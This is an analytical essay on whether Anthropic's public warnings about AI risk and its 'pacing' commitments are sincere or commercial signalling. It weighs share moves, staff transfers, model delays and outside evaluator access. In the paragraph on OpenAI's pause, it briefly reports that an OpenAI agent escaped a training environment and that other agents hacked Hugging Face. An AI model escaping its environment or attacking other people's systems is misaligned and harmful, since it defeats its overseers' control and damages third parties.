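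Yet the discovery and good benchmark scores would have impressed people without any warning about losing control. The advertising theory explains the warnings only if they benefit the company more than ordinary boasting would, by enough to outweigh the harm they do. Some investors think the harm is considerable. On the podcast that started the August quarrel, Baker said that Amodei was feeding the public's dislike of AI, which had contributed to opposition to data centres and was making business difficult. Warnings can also provoke governments. In June the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, though Kahn does not say that the company's warnings were the reason.

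Baker and Sacks criticised the same man on the same programme, but their complaints are hard to reconcile. Baker thought the warnings were bad for the industry, while Sacks thought they were a strategy for winning. They could both be right if the warnings hurt every AI company but hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. That would be raising rivals' costs through public opinion, and nobody has shown that it happened.

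The stock market's reaction is the evidence people cite most. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of the delay. According to a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg and The Straits Times (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, 2026), the shares were up about 8 per cent, at \$98.85, in early trading on 30 November, after selling at \$83 in the public offering and dipping below that the week before.

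That implies a previous closing price of about \$91.50, so the shares had already risen more than 10 per cent from their low before Amodei published anything. That day, investors were also reacting to the encryption discovery and to whatever was moving the rest of the market. The rise makes it hard to argue that investors saw the delay as a serious loss, but it doesn't show that they rewarded the warning. They may have been relieved that the delay was only six weeks, or thought better security made the company a safer investment.

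There is less evidence about customers. Bloomberg, as quoted by Kahn, put Anthropic's annual rate of revenue at \$65 billion in August, up from \$47 billion in May, and attributed the growth partly to demand for its coding tools. Amodei had been warning about AI for years by then, so his warnings had not driven customers away in large numbers. The figures don't show whether the warnings attracted any customers, because companies have an obvious reason to buy coding tools that is unrelated to AI risk.

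### How much the companies gave up

Amodei began his November essay with a version of the independent-origin argument, writing that he had worked on AI's risks as early as 2016, "long before Anthropic was founded". His early work has no bearing on Sacks's point about fixed costs. Amodei's better evidence is that Anthropic had delayed products and moved staff, which could have been costly enough to show sincerity.

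Let $C$ be the cost of such an action, $B$ its commercial benefit, including good publicity, and $V$ the value that a sincere company places on the added safety. An insincere company acts if $B > C$, and a sincere one acts if $B + V > C$. Observers can therefore distinguish them only when

$$B < C < B + V.$$

If a delay costs a company \$1 billion but earns it \$1.5 billion in investors' goodwill, sincere and insincere companies will both delay. The same delay would be good evidence of sincerity if the goodwill were worth only \$200 million. A large sacrifice can therefore be a poor signal, and the share price matters because it is a clue to $B$.

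A company gives up almost nothing by saying it supports "pacing". Twelve days before the November statements, Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what the word meant in practice, and that pacing was much easier to endorse than any of the flawed ways of doing it. In September, the heads of several companies endorsed it within a day. Any company that thought the public was frightened would have done the same.

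Anthropic's own waiting period is only slightly more informative, because a company seeking only publicity would probably accept the same terms. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic may use it for safety and security work but not for research on making future models more capable. On the earlier assumption of a 25 per cent speed-up, the wait delays progress by less than three days per model. Amodei called it an experiment, so Anthropic can end it at any time.

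The delay to the next model is a stronger signal. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training, the long first stage in building a model, from November to January at the earliest. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". He also said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay put nearly half of that lead at risk.

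But outsiders can't easily tell whether the company would have been ready in November anyway. Amodei said no safety or security incident caused the delay, but it could also have had technical causes. Some of what Anthropic did with the time was also good for business. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and any company with valuable models wants to stop people stealing them.

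Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better systems for detecting misuse, and is moving over 100 technical staff to safety and security. Karpf mentions advertisements for entry-level jobs at the company that pay around \$400,000. At that rate, 100 people cost \$40 million a year. Anthropic loses even more by giving up the research they would otherwise have done, since the group includes some of the most senior people working on capabilities. A company interested only in appearances could have moved fewer people, or less valuable ones. The staff move is probably the best of Anthropic's signals, though it will take a year or so to see whether they stay in their new jobs.

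OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". But one of its agents had just escaped from a training environment, a few months after others had hacked Hugging Face. A company with no concern for humanity would also stop a system that was attacking other people's computers, because it could be sued. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI was worried about its own agents, but weak evidence that it feared human extinction.

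Karpf objects that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". A delay would have cost Anthropic money, so it would have been evidence that the worry was sincere. The decision not to delay is less damaging than Karpf implies, because someone who sincerely held Amodei's views would still want the money from the sale. Amodei thinks a halt to AI development is neither possible nor desirable, and he wants Anthropic to stay near the front so that others copy its safety practices.

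### Requests that would bind the companies

Asking for strict rules costs a company little unless the rules are likely to become law. If a law would cost Anthropic \$5 billion and has a 2 per cent chance of passing, asking for it has an expected cost of \$100 million, which favourable publicity might cover. In September the president was calling the whole subject a hoax, and any federal bill would need his signature. By the end of November the odds of a law passing had improved, and Amodei addressed his principles to state and foreign governments as well, which are more likely to act on them. So his request was riskier than it would have been in the spring.

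Anthropic already accepted one of its proposed requirements in October, when it agreed to let METR's evaluators work inside the company. Karpf had predicted that this arrangement would fail without government enforcement. He thought evaluators working at Anthropic for much less pay than the people around them would end up applying for jobs there, and he compared them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. METR's November finding is some evidence against him, since it embarrassed Anthropic when the company was about to sell shares and had been calling for a slower pace. But it is only one finding, from the first weeks of the arrangement. The evidence would be stronger if METR were still publishing unwelcome results after several years, or if a law prevented Anthropic from ending METR's access.

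The easiest point to attack is that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone, while Anthropic has adopted 14. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, multiplies 14 days by an assumed six generations of models and concludes that Amodei is offering humanity 84 extra days. Häggström says even this figure is too high, because it assumes that no progress happens during the wait. With the 25 per cent speed-up, the total is about 17 days. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should delay whether or not its competitors agree to.

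Amodei could answer that a long wait by one company would only let a less careful one take the lead. That is a reasonable argument for a law, but a company that wanted credit for a sacrifice it did not expect to make would say the same thing. Anthropic could make its position more credible by committing now to a 60-day wait that begins as soon as two named competitors accept the same terms. It would not have to wait if they refused, and it could no longer use competition as an excuse once they agreed.

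### Support from people without shares

Some of the people who want limits have no commercial stake in them. In a letter about the growing risks, published on 30 November, the British government's AI Security Institute found that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute sells no models, although Anthropic and OpenAI have contributed to its research fund. Burnham is less independent, since he had talked to Amodei and Hassabis two days before his warning.

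The institute's assessment supports the first step in Carpenter's test, the model of the public interest. If nobody can show that safety methods will work on the next generation of models, a rule that delays it may be worth having even if it enriches Anthropic. But the assessment is not evidence that Amodei's particular rule is the right one, or of why he proposed it.

Independent supporters of limits also tend to want more than the companies do. Häggström wants the companies to stop. Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's legal framework but considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". A company would ask for less than these supporters do whether it had co-opted their cause or honestly disagreed with them about what is feasible.

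Employees are in between, since many of them own shares but few of them decide strategy. The word "pacing" seems to have come from one of them, Jasmine Wang, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in favour of it, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), written by three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed. Executives who endorsed pacing may therefore have been trying to keep their staff as well as to impress regulators. The three researchers say that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. The reasons for the dismissal are in dispute, and they deny being the source of a leak. But tolerating internal critics would have been much easier for OpenAI than pausing a training run, and easier for outsiders to verify.
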